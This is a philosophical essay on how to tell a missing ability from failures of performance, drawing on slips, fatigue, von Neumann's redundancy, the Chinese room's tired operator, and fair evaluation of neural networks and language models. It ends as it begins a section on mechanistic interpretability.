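A slip usually leaves an ability intact, while a mistake may or may not, depending on what was wrong with the plan. If Ben believes that a sealed roll holds forty coins when it holds fifty, he does everything he planned to do and still gets the wrong total. This mistake doesn't show that he can't count, because he would get the right total if someone corrected his belief about the roll. A child who counts some coins twice because she thinks it makes no difference also does exactly what she planned, but her plan shows that she doesn't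 yet understand counting.

### Whether a tired person keeps the ability

Philosophers have studied the same problem in simple objects. A fragile glass tends to break when struck, but not if it is inside thick packing material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports the usual description, in which the glass keeps its disposition to break and the packing masks it. This is a problem for the view that being disposed to break when struck just means that the glass would break if struck. Some philosophers defend that definition by saying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its wrapping.

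Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, ask whether masking can explain errors in arithmetic. If a loud noise distracts someone who is adding and causes her to make a slip in carrying, they agree that she was following the same rule all along. The noise masked her disposition, as packing masks a glass's fragility. But they also imagine Saul, who has silence, coffee, pencils and paper, and still forgets to carry when he adds 187 and 23, although nothing outside him interferes.

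Handfield and Bird argue that an agent lacks a disposition if what would mask it is inside the agent. Joon, who is lactose intolerant, can drink milk comfortably if he mixes in lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. Jim's body makes its own lactase. We say that Joon is lactose intolerant and has taken an antidote, but we say that Jim isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that he is intolerant with a built-in antidote. Similarly, Handfield and Bird conclude that if Saul's own forgetfulness makes him go wrong, he lacks a straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

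This objection matters for Ben because tiredness is inside him too. One answer is that Ben loses the ability overnight and regains it after sleeping. David Lewis observed in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that dispositions come and go, as when annoyances make a man short-tempered and peace and quiet soothe him. But this answer oddly implies that Ben stops being able to count at about midnight on a long shift.

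Another of Handfield and Bird's examples suggests a better answer. A pile of uranium can be disposed to melt down even though the whole reactor, which has rods that drop automatically to stop the reaction, is not. Similarly, whatever part of Ben does the counting may keep its disposition even though Ben as a whole, because he tires, is not disposed to count correctly at midnight. We can also ascribe a less demanding ability to him. *Minkish dispositions*, by Alan Hájek, discusses dispositions that a thing has even though it *might* not display them when the occasion arises. An ability to count that allows for occasional slips is of this sort, and nobody has an ability to count of any other sort. On any of these descriptions, Ben needs sleep before he can count reliably again, whereas the four-year-old still needs to be taught how.

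### The paralysed thinker

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him with a drug derived from curare while he was fully awake. The drug blocks signals from nerves to muscles, so Smith could not move, speak or breathe unaided. Afterwards he reported that he had been clear-headed throughout, and could describe what had happened around him. Someone who walked in halfway through without knowing about the drug would have had no behavioural reason to think he understood anything.

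Adrian Owen and colleagues reported a more lasting case in 2006. They asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through the rooms of her house. Brain scans showed activity in the same areas as in healthy volunteers, and the pattern changed with the instruction. In a 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues, one patient answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and moving around familiar places for the other.

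These cases rule out any version of step 1 that requires a system to display reliable behaviour. At most, having a mind implies that a system *would* behave coherently if nothing blocked it. But the same could be said of almost anything. The claim that a stone would talk if it weren't blocked has the same form as the true claim about Smith, but no comparable evidence supports it. We know what the drug blocks and that it wears off, and Smith could talk before and after. The woman's abilities had another outlet, which the scanner could detect.

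### Four kinds of failure

One of the failures Sloman expected from the person in Searle's room was cussedness, which is a matter of will because a cussed worker could do the next step but refuses. Slips, fatigue and unwillingness all differ from a lookup table's failures in ways we can often observe from outside.

| Kind of failure | How it varies over time and cases | What removes it | What it shows about the ability |
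|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered. The same person usually gets the same case right on another attempt. | Checking, or doing the step again | Very little, unless slips are so frequent that successes look like luck |
| Fatigue | Grows with hours of work and shrinks after rest. Demanding cases often suffer most. | Rest, or shorter shifts | How long the person can use the ability, but not whether it is there |
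| Unwillingness | Follows the person's reasons, so it may start or stop suddenly and affect only some tasks. | A reason to cooperate | Nothing directly. A selective refusal may even show that the person understood the task. |
| Coverage failure | Recurs on the same kind of case, whatever the time of day | New knowledge, a corrected rule or a new part | The ability is missing for cases of that kind |

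Several kinds of failure can occur together. A tired person slips more often, and a bored one may stop trying. One kind can also look like another, as when a schoolboy who can't do long division says he can't be bothered.

A coverage failure doesn't always show that a general ability is missing. The four-year-old can count, but only to twelve. Whether we say she understands counting depends on how much we expect of someone who understands it, and on Sloman's cluster view there is no exact standard.

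### A million steps and a vote

Suppose the person in Searle's room has to perform a million steps, each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip, the slips are independent, and one slip spoils the result. The chance of getting through without a slip is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100,

or about 4 in 10^44. On average, there would be a hundred slips.

Now suppose three people do each step independently, and an error-free majority vote settles the step before they go on to the next. If p is the chance that one person slips, the chance that at least two of the three slip is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1/10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million. Over a million steps we would expect about 0.03 wrong votes, so the chance of a perfect run is about e^−0.03, or 0.97.

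The improvement depends heavily on the assumptions. If the workers tire and each slips once in 1,000 steps, the chance of a perfect run falls from 97 percent to about 5 percent. If they stay fresh, but one slip in a hundred comes from a loud noise that makes all three go wrong together, that adds an average of one wrong vote per million steps, and the chance falls to about 36 percent.

The formula for the vote appears in the mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine or a nervous system could work reliably when each of its parts sometimes fails. A vote isn't enough, because some component has to count it. If that component also errs once in 10,000 steps, the chance of a perfect run in our example returns to roughly e^−100. Von Neumann pointed out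 that a machine whose result comes from a single final component can't be more reliable than that component.

His solution was to send every message along a bundle of wires instead of one wire. In the version he worked out in most detail, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a signal, and "no" if at most 7 percent do. Anything in between is a malfunction. Errors would build up as bundles passed through one operation after another, so he added a stage that restores the majority. One way to do this is to shuffle the wires and take the majority signal in each group of three. If a tenth of the wires are wrong, the same formula gives 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028, so only 2.8 percent are wrong after one round, provided the majority step itself makes no errors. The wires are shuffled because those from the same source may share an error.

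If components fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann's method gives a bundle of 1,000 wires a failure rate of about 3 percent, and a bundle of 10,000 a rate of less than one in a billion. But if the components fail more than about 1.07 percent of the time, larger bundles can't make failures as rare as we like. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for an average of eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of his time, but not unreasonable for something with as many small parts as a brain.

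Redundancy of this kind can't repair a coverage failure. Von Neumann first designs a network as though its components were perfect, and only then multiplies the parts. If the design can't handle some case, every copy will have the same gap. For example, if three tireless clerks use the misprinted copy of Levesque's addition pamphlet to add twenty prices that end in 99 cents, all three will get the same wrong total, so taking a vote won't correct it.

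Different designs can do better, since one may cover a case that another misses. But even people working separately tend to miss some of the same cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 people separately write programs to the same specification, and ran each program on a million test cases. Programs failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

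When Sloman says that the lookup table is unreliable "in a deeper way", he can't mean that it fails more often. A clerk who has a correct copy of the pamphlet but slips once in 10,000 lookups will get about 6 percent of his totals wrong, since each total takes 600 lookups. A machine that never slips but uses the misprinted copy will get fewer than 0.1 percent wrong on random lists, so it is the better choice for those lists. But if three clerks voted on each lookup and the votes were counted without error, only about one total in 55,000 would be wrong, while no number of votes among identical machines would correct a single error.

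### When to accept the excuse

Someone defending the ascription of an ability can describe any failure as a mere failure of performance. For example, an owner might say that his parrot understands division but is too shy to show it. If he gives a new excuse after each failure, no result can count against his claim, so none of the results supports it. He should say in advance what would restore the performance, and we should then check whether it does.

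If fatigue is to blame, performance should recover after rest, though one night may not be enough. Gregory Belenky and colleagues (2003) limited some volunteers to five hours in bed a night for a week, and their reactions were still slower than normal after three nights of eight hours. So a tired person who still does badly after a night's rest may have the ability. But someone who is still wrong about the same cases after a month's holiday probably isn't suffering from fatigue.

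People who slip can often notice and correct their errors without being told, as Patrick Rabbitt found in 1966 when he studied people pressing keys in response to signals. Correcting an error unprompted is better evidence of an ability than giving a correct second answer after being asked "Are you sure?", since a person who is guessing may also change his answer when asked. We should check whether he changes his right answers as readily as his wrong ones.

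Self-correction also helps with a puzzle from Saul Kripke that Handfield and Bird discuss. In it, a person uses "plus" for a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 plus 57, he says 5. Someone who means ordinary addition could give the same answer by mistake, but would normally withdraw it after checking the sum, while the person following the other rule would see nothing to withdraw. Kripke would reply that different rules could fit the checking too. That may be a good reply to a philosopher who wants to define what following a rule is, but self-correction can still be evidence in ordinary cases.

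The last check is to remove demands that have nothing to do with the ability in question. Firestone's examples show that this can either reveal an ability or strengthen the evidence that it is missing. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Babies shown objects resting on a surface or floating without support looked longer at the floating ones, as though surprised. Another team raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language, to test whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which was better evidence that he lacked the competence than a failure to speak would have been.

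However, a test can become so easy that it no longer measures the ability. Ben would get the right total if we gave him a coin-counting machine, but so would someone who couldn't count. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, reports a definition by Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin. A model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. The definition allows for failures caused by unwillingness or bad conditions, but someone has to decide which conditions are appropriate before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone like the parrot's owner could explain away any failure by blaming the conditions.

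### Fair tests for machines

The table's second row may not apply to most machines. According to *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, researchers can run a vision algorithm through as many trials as they like without worrying about fatigue. But machines have other limits, and Firestone argues that we should allow for these as psychologists allow for the limits of infants and animals. He asks how similar machines are to people, which he treats as a separate question from whether they have minds.

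Many of his examples are neural networks trained to label pictures. Some confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the pattern only looks a bit like a crossword. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a choice of labels from the list, and people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other researchers gave networks a simulated human retina and looked for changes to a picture that would still fool them. The changes that made these networks call a cat a dog also made it look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

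Some failures persist under fair conditions. Nine networks of a common type performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People could learn one such problem from six examples, but the best network was still near chance after a million. There were only two possible answers, and neither poor eyesight nor an unfair choice of labels could explain the difference. Firestone compares these networks to Nim. The conclusion applies only to networks like those tested, though. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, question an earlier suggestion that visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which such networks lack.

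Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so that the term doesn't presuppose human-like knowledge. They complain that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but rarely question whether its failure shows incompetence. They call this failing "auxiliary oversight" and describe three kinds of factor that researchers overlook.

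A model can fail a test because the task makes a demand that is irrelevant to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which sentence it rated as more probable. A model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for a test of whether a model can track someone's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right probabilities.

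Comparisons can also place different demands on people and models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

The second factor is too little computation. Many models fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps, like a student who needs pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

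The third is interference from another process. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. They found that the network had formed a general method, but its test results didn't show this at first because answers it had memorized earlier still interfered. The person at the copying machine had much the same problem when the card sequence interfered with counting.

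Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure is auxiliary when its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. This is a better rule than asking whether people would find the demand trivial, but applying it usually requires looking inside the system. They also warn against dismissing a method merely because people use a different one. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible, so a network with its own way of adding could be competent, but one that relied on a huge lookup table would not be.

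A dispute over analogy puzzles shows how hard the rule can be to apply. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If counting was the only obstacle, helping the models count should restore their performance on new shuffled alphabets. Their failure without help would still be evidence that they couldn't count reliably.

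## Behaviour that depends on a human operator

Ben's tiredness doesn't show that he can't count, because he can do it again after a night's sleep. Yet Sloman objects that the answers from Searle's Chinese room depend on an operator, a person who must keep working for a system to produce its behaviour, and who may get tired, bored or stubborn. People who speak Chinese get tired, bored and stubborn too. If that is no reason to doubt their understanding, we need to know why it is a reason to doubt the room's.

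### Whose boredom it is

Suppose the rules in the room produce the conversation of a woman called Mei, who likes football and hates talking about the weather. Tom, who knows no Chinese, carries out the rules. If a visitor keeps talking about the weather, Mei's replies get shorter, and she may ask to change the subject. If the visitor mentions a famous cup final, she cheers up. Block notes that any normal person would get bored in a long Turing test, and that some people might devote nearly every remark to complaining about it. A program that imitated such a person well would have to produce those complaints.

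Tom's boredom has different effects from Mei's. He can't tell which messages are about football, so he is as likely to lose concentration during those as during the ones about rain. When he does, he may skip a line of the rulebook and send the visitor a meaningless string of characters or half a sentence. Mei's beliefs and desires don't explain these errors. Tom also has to take as much care over her bored replies as over her enthusiastic ones, so she can be bored while he is enjoying himself.

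This suggests an answer to the puzzle, which is that a person's own boredom is part of the mind we ascribe to them, unlike an operator's boredom. If Ana gives a curt answer because a meeting bores her, her boredom fits with everything else we ascribe to her. But if Tom skips a line, we have to talk about Tom's beliefs and goals instead of Mei's.

The answer is correct but incomplete, because people's beliefs and goals don't explain everything that goes wrong with them either. Some people with epilepsy have absence seizures, in which they stop in mid-sentence for a few seconds and then carry on, often unaware of the gap. A visitor might see much the same thing when Tom looks out of the window, but nobody thinks that a person who has such seizures lacks a mind. Needing someone else's cooperation doesn't rule out a mind either. Scott Smith, the anaesthetist who let colleagues paralyse him, would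 have died if they had stopped helping him breathe, but they were only keeping him alive while he did his own thinking.

Tom, by contrast, carries out every step of Mei's conversation, so his lapses can change any word of it. A neuron can fail too, but Tom, unlike a neuron, has goals of his own. If he goes on strike, or takes a bribe to swap two characters whenever they come up, we can make sense of the room's behaviour only as Tom's. To predict what the room will do next week, we have to know what both Tom and Mei want.

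This is a good practical reason not to depend on the room. It is much weaker evidence that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because Tom would get just as bored whether it did or not, and a failure that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probability that the room understands. On the constitutive reading, Tom's moods could help determine whether Mei has a mind, and she might gain one because he got a pay rise, which is hard to believe. Sloman's remark about operators is therefore best read as a warning about reliance.

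### The systems reply

Talking about Mei and Tom as two subjects assumes a version of the systems reply, which Searle attributes to people at Berkeley and rejects. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, his scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does all the working in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside the man. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

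This doesn't follow as it stands, since a part can have features that the whole lacks. Tom's brain, for example, weighs about a kilo and a half, but Tom weighs much more. Searle's opponents can therefore say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that the only reason to believe in a second subsystem that understands is that it passes Turing's test, and that the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

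The remark about squiggles is a weak argument because it describes what the man knows about the symbols and assumes that the subsystem knows no more. The complaint about Turing's test is better, since someone whose only reason for saying that Mei understands is that her answers are good has begged the question. But Sloman would also look at the rules to see, for example, whether they let Mei notice and correct a mistake in what she has stored, or form desires of her own. Searle would call this more symbol manipulation. They would then be disagreeing about what understanding is, and memorizing the rulebook doesn't help to settle that.

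Memorizing the rules produces a strange case for anyone who judges minds by coherence. Suppose Tom has learned them by heart and has been up all night. A friend asks in English whether he is tired, and he says he is exhausted. Someone asks the same thing in Chinese, and the reply is that Mei slept well. If both replies express one person's beliefs, that person is badly confused, but if there are two speakers, each may be coherent. Searle can avoid both descriptions by saying that the Chinese reply, like a recorded announcement, doesn't express anyone's belief.

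### One personality running another

McCarthy sided with Berkeley. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He says everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but contends that Jekyll does, provided Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Jekyll and Hyde, in Stevenson's story, seem to time-share a body, as several people's programs can take turns on one processor. In Searle's example, Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll. In computing, an interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions one by one and carries them out. McCarthy returned to the comparison in his notes *Themes from John Searle* (1987), where he remarks that we want to say a specific program, rather than the machine, can do something. If a chess program beats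 me, for example, I don't credit the interpreter that ran it.

McCarthy's distinction between taking turns and interpreting helps with tired operators, though he doesn't discuss them. If Jekyll and Hyde take turns, Hyde may refuse to give up the body or return it in poor condition, but he can't garble Jekyll's sentences. If Hyde interprets Jekyll, Jekyll can't finish a sentence without Hyde's attention, so Sloman's objection applies to this arrangement. When a program gives wrong results, programmers can run it on a different interpreter to find out where the fault is. Similarly, we could give the rulebook to someone more careful than Tom, and if Mei then made sense, we would conclude that the fault was Tom's.

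In McCarthy's view, writing the rules would require simulating most of a human personality, which was far beyond the psychology of his day. He suggests that if people could easily write, memorize and carry out such rules, we might meet the results often enough to have words for the man's "primary" personality and the Chinese one that he gives rise to. This may explain some of our reluctance to say that Mei understands anything, but it doesn't show that she does. Interpreters also run programs that only sort names, so the comparison can help us decide where to look for understanding, but it doesn't establish that there is any.

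### Speed and the right causal powers

Sloman thinks the case of the weary operator supports Searle's demand for the right causal powers, because a mind needs machinery that will keep it going. He says it doesn't support Searle's other conclusions, including the conclusion that nobody could create a mind just by designing the right program.

The two philosophers seem to have different powers in mind. Hauser accuses Searle of speaking ambiguously of causal powers equal to those of brains. Brains can control behaviour dependably in many kinds of circumstances, and Searle holds that they also have a separate power to produce mental states. Tom's boredom shows only that he isn't good at controlling behaviour dependably. A silicon chip might be excellent at it, but Searle would not conclude that the chip had mental states. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes him as saying that a robot which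 functioned successfully in the world might still be "a total zombie", with no mental states.

The causal power that interests Dennett is speed. He imagines two systems that run the same program, one about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied with string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. For this reason, he says, we may call only the fast one a mind. Speed matters in his view because of how it compares with the pace of events, not because it adds some mysterious ingredient. In a world where everything happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

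At one step a second, without sleep, Tom would take eleven and a half days to carry out a million steps. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If Mei's program needed that many, Tom would take about 32 million years to produce one second of her thinking. Sloman removes the delay by imagining a speeded-up human being, but this makes the boredom much worse, because each second of Mei's conversation would feel to Tom like 32 million years of work.

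Delay doesn't seem important in Searle's version of the Chinese room. Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, explain this by comparing his room to an early computer doing a batch job, with all the input ready at the start and a printout at the end. They propose versions in which new messages keep interrupting the operator, who has to manage several tasks as people do. In such a room, a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one, for example if a visitor shouts that a shelf is about to fall and the reply comes after it has fallen.

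It is less clear that slowness removes a mind. If a drug slowed Ana down by a factor of a million, she would be helpless, but it would be odd to say that she had stopped believing that the deadline was Wednesday. Dennett leaves open whether some patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains may be normal apart from being terribly slow, count as demented. His view implies that the same system could have a mind in a slow world and lack one in ours. That is reasonable if "mind" means the ability to cope with one's surroundings, but surprising if it means having beliefs.

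Dennett thought it possible that only organic tissue could run the right program fast enough. Each neuron might be a tiny computer that used its own molecules to compute faster than any electronic model could. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that signals would spread too slowly inside the cell for this to work, and Dennett admits that his idea is very likely hopeless. But if it were true, the brain would have special causal powers that anyone could detect by timing what it did, whereas the powers Searle attributes to the brain would make no such difference.

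### A perfectly dutiful operator

Suppose that Tom works at any speed we like and never tires, slips or complains. If all we know is that he hasn't failed so far, Sloman's objection still stands, because a run of passed tests can't establish how a system will act in new cases. We would also have to know why he hasn't failed. For example, we might know that he has taken a vow and keeps his vows, or that a fresh operator relieves him every hour. We would then know something about how the room works, even if some of it concerned a man's character rather than a circuit.

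With that knowledge, Sloman could only doubt the rules, such as whether they can handle a question that nobody foresaw. If they can, it is hard to see why he should deny that this room understands. He could appeal to his later claim that the right sort of cause must produce the processes, and say that a sense of duty is the wrong sort. But if Tom's sense of duty is as dependable as a transistor, Sloman would need to explain what difference the sort of cause makes to Mei.

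Searle would not change his mind. The man in his Chinese room followed the program faithfully from the start, since his answers were as good as a native speaker's. In a later passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle says that a program's specification leaves out "the biologically specific powers of the brain" to cause thought. On his view, then, the man would not come to understand Chinese by following the steps, however faithfully. Searle would say the same if a chip took Tom's place.

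Dennett objects that nobody could detect these powers from outside. He asks how Searle knows that left-handed people have them, if perfect control of behaviour is no evidence for them. Their brains might only mimic the kind that produces real understanding. Searle could answer that left-handed people are built much as he is, as Sloman could about other people in general, but Searle hasn't said which similarities matter.

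### Bodies with other people in control

In one of Block's examples, an army of people controls a robot body, doing the work of its brain. They follow a machine table, which lists what to do for each combination of an internal state and an input, and which state to enter next. Each person is responsible for one square of the table. One soldier might have the square for state 412 and a tap on the shoulder. Whenever that combination comes up, he makes the body turn round and announces that the state is now 413. Block once used this body, which is functionally equivalent to a person, to argue that something could have the right functional organization without having a mind.

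Boredom would affect this body differently from Searle's room. If the soldier responsible for state 412 falls asleep, the body will ignore every tap on the shoulder it receives in that state but otherwise behave normally. The cause is the sleeping soldier, and waking him fixes the problem, but from outside it looks like a coverage failure because it recurs on the same kind of case.

The philosopher William Lycan objected that the example misleads us by making us look too closely. If we were the size of a molecule and stood in someone's sensory cortex, it might seem absurd that the things bouncing around us had anything to do with experience. Block agrees that this changes one's intuitions. He answers with a version in which a single little man does the whole job by following a table on the wall, so that we can't attribute the impression to a crowd of busy figures. But he warns that intuitions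 about such cases are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone.

Unlike Searle, Block believes that some systems in which people manipulate the symbols are intelligent. He would call such a system unintelligent if the causal relations among its states did not match those among our mental states. By this standard, Tom's presence is not evidence for or against Mei having a mind. We would have to find out whether the states her rules give her affect one another as a Chinese speaker's do.

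The puppet in Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) has no human operator. A computer on Mars controls its human-looking body by radio, using a vast list of what a typical person would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The distance between the body and its controls does not show that the puppet has no mind. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons keep the narrator's brain in a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to his body, which goes to work deep under Tulsa, and he goes on thinking throughout. If Peacocke's puppet has no mind, the reason is that a lookup table controls it, and moving the table into its skull would make no difference.

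(Dennett would have another complaint about a real puppet of this kind. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to get here from Mars, so the puppet would duck six minutes after someone threw a ball at it.)

Sloman's worry about operators doesn't apply to the puppet, because a computer controls it and no Martian has to stay awake for it to work. The worry would return if a clever Martian took over from the computer and watched through the puppet's eyes. There would then certainly be a mind behind the behaviour, but it would belong to the Martian and not the puppet.

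### Operators who supply the intelligence

Block compares such cases to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies to whatever we say only because someone at the other end thinks of them. He also mentions a notorious "machine" that had a very small man hidden inside, answering the questions. The hidden man supplies the intelligence, while Tom only executes rules. Both systems stop when the operator goes home, so dependence on a person doesn't distinguish them.

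Changing the operator is a better test. If Sue replaces Tom, Mei will still like football and remember what the visitor told her, but if someone else picks up the radio, we should expect different opinions and memories.

Even Tom has to understand something. *Weak Strong AI* reports Margaret Boden's point that the man in Searle's room must recognize the symbols and understand the English rulebook. Rules differ in how much they leave to the person who follows them. A call-centre worker whose script says "apologize if the customer sounds upset" has to notice that someone is upset. If Searle's rulebook contained only the instruction "write a sensible reply", it would be useless to anyone who didn't know Chinese. Many real operators therefore follow rules and also use their own understanding.

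Petters and Jung suggest that if the man in the room could make notes while messages kept coming in, he might eventually learn to understand Chinese. But as long as he kept following the rules, his knowledge of Chinese wouldn't change Mei's replies, so it couldn't be what made them good.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a version of the thought experiment in which Searle works inside a robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He says he would still understand nothing but the rules. By contrast, a person who operates a robot by remote control can see what its arms are reaching for.

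At the Avatar Robot Café in Tokyo, which the company Ory Laboratory opened as a permanent café in 2021, people who can't easily leave home because of illness or disability operate the robots that take orders and chat to customers. If a customer asks a robot about its favourite film, the answer is the operator's. If the customer is dull, the operator may get bored and give shorter replies. Here the operator's boredom is part of the mind we are ascribing. A customer who finds the robot witty has recognized a real sense of humour, and their only possible mistake is to think it is the robot's rather than the operator's.

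NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, is harder to describe because its controller can change. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it in October 2025, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled it as it fetched water and loaded a dishwasher. 1X planned to have software do many chores, with a remote worker available for those the software had not learned. Dennett had bet that any robot he saw with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it, "locally or remotely". NEO was less clever than C3PO, but a human did control it in Stern's test. Limited computing speed, Dennett's reason for the bet, may not explain why. The fastest supercomputers now far exceed Sejnowski's figure of 10^15 operations a second, and programs can converse at normal speed, so NEO probably needed help because its software lacked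 the skills.

The owner of such a robot needs to know who or what is controlling it at any given time. Suppose the robot keeps a wooden bowl out of the dishwasher. If a remote worker made that choice, the worker knew that dishwashers can crack wood, and we can expect them to keep wooden spoons out too. If the software made it, the software may have learned something about wood or only something about that bowl. The owner couldn't work out which from a month of sensible choices by the worker.

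## How knowledge of a system's design can support ascriptions of understanding

The robot's owner might be able to predict what it will do with a wooden spoon by learning how its software sorts dishes, but not by watching it with the same wooden bowl for another month. In step 4, Sloman turns to the design stance and recommends this kind of knowledge of a system's design.

A proofreader who checks the table and procedures in Book B, the pamphlet in Levesque's addition example, can conclude that anyone who follows it will get the right total for any of the 10^200 possible lists, even though she hasn't added up a single one. If she has the misprinted copy, she will find the error, which random tests would probably miss, and can work out which lists will get a wrong total, including the shopkeeper's prices.

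This works because every total depends on the same few parts. In Book A, the giant lookup table, each total has its own entry, so a proofreader would have to check all 10^200 of them. Knowledge of a design can also lower our confidence. If we know how Book A works, we expect nothing from an incomplete copy beyond the lists it contains.

The proofreader also assumes, without proof, that the clerk has the copy she checked, that he will follow it, and that the ink won't fade. Her only evidence for this is past experience, but she has plenty of experience with clerks and ink in general. She also needs to know what counts as a right answer, which arithmetic settles for sums. Nothing settles it for conversation, so nobody could prove in the same way that a program will always reply sensibly. Sloman instead lists features that a system's design might have.

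### Sloman's design conditions

Sloman gives about a dozen conditions for saying that a system uses symbols to refer to things. In keeping with his cluster view, he offers them as prototypical rather than necessary. He doesn't explain how each condition relates to reliability, but at least five would let a system handle a kind of case that it otherwise could not.

A system with structured symbols builds complex symbols out of simple ones, and what each complex symbol expresses depends on its parts and how they are combined. A program with separate symbols for "burnt", "hamburger" and "omelette" can represent a burnt omelette even if every story so far has been about hamburgers. With symbols for 100 conditions and 100 dishes, it can represent 10,000 combinations, most of which its programmer never thought about. It may still misjudge some of them. For example, it might wrongly predict that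 a customer who orders crème brûlée ("burnt cream") will storm out because the top is brown.

Inference lets a system answer questions whose answers nobody has stored. If a story says that a man left before the waiter brought the bill, and that the restaurant takes payment only after bringing the bill, the system can infer that he didn't pay. Sloman thought that the AI programs of 1985 could make only restricted, mostly uncreative inferences.

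A system that can detect and correct errors can recover from storing something false. Suppose it stores the sentence "The man dined alone" and later stores "His wife complained about her soup." It can detect the conflict and try to find out which sentence to reject. Programs of the time did something similar when they removed wrong guesses about blurred images or checked that the assumptions behind a plan still held.

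Sloman thinks checking also helps explain how a machine could distinguish truth from falsehood. In ordinary computer logic, 1 could stand for "false" and 0 for "true" if we also swapped "and" with "or", and every calculation would go on as before. A machine that checks its stored statements treats the two values differently, because it keeps the statements that pass and rejects the ones that fail.

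An extendable language matters when no combination of existing symbols fits a case. Sloman's example is the concept of mass in Einstein's physics, which nobody can define in Newton's terms. Physicists learn it through a theory that connects it with other concepts, and he thinks a machine could acquire new symbols in the same way. Without this ability, the machine would have to describe every new situation in old terms, even when they fitted badly.

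Motives let a system act when nobody has told it what to do. Suppose a kitchen robot has one instruction, to stir a pot, and its camera shows a child reaching for the stove. The robot has the information but no reason to use it, unless it also wants people to be safe. Sloman adds that it would need some way of comparing motives, so that it could decide whether to protect the child or keep stirring. Motives of its own might also make the robot a worse servant, since it could choose to do something other than stir, but it could still be reliable in the sense of step 1, as an enemy can be.

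A system that meets these five conditions can attempt a wider range of cases, but it could still reason badly and get them wrong. To know what to expect of it, we also have to find out how well its parts work, which in a language model requires identifying them first.

### Finding mechanisms in language models

A language model is a large network of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Training adjusts billions of numbers, which determine how strongly the neurons affect one another, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a text. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so even its makers have no written version to check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the rules afterwards by recording how active the neurons are and changing this activity to see what happens.

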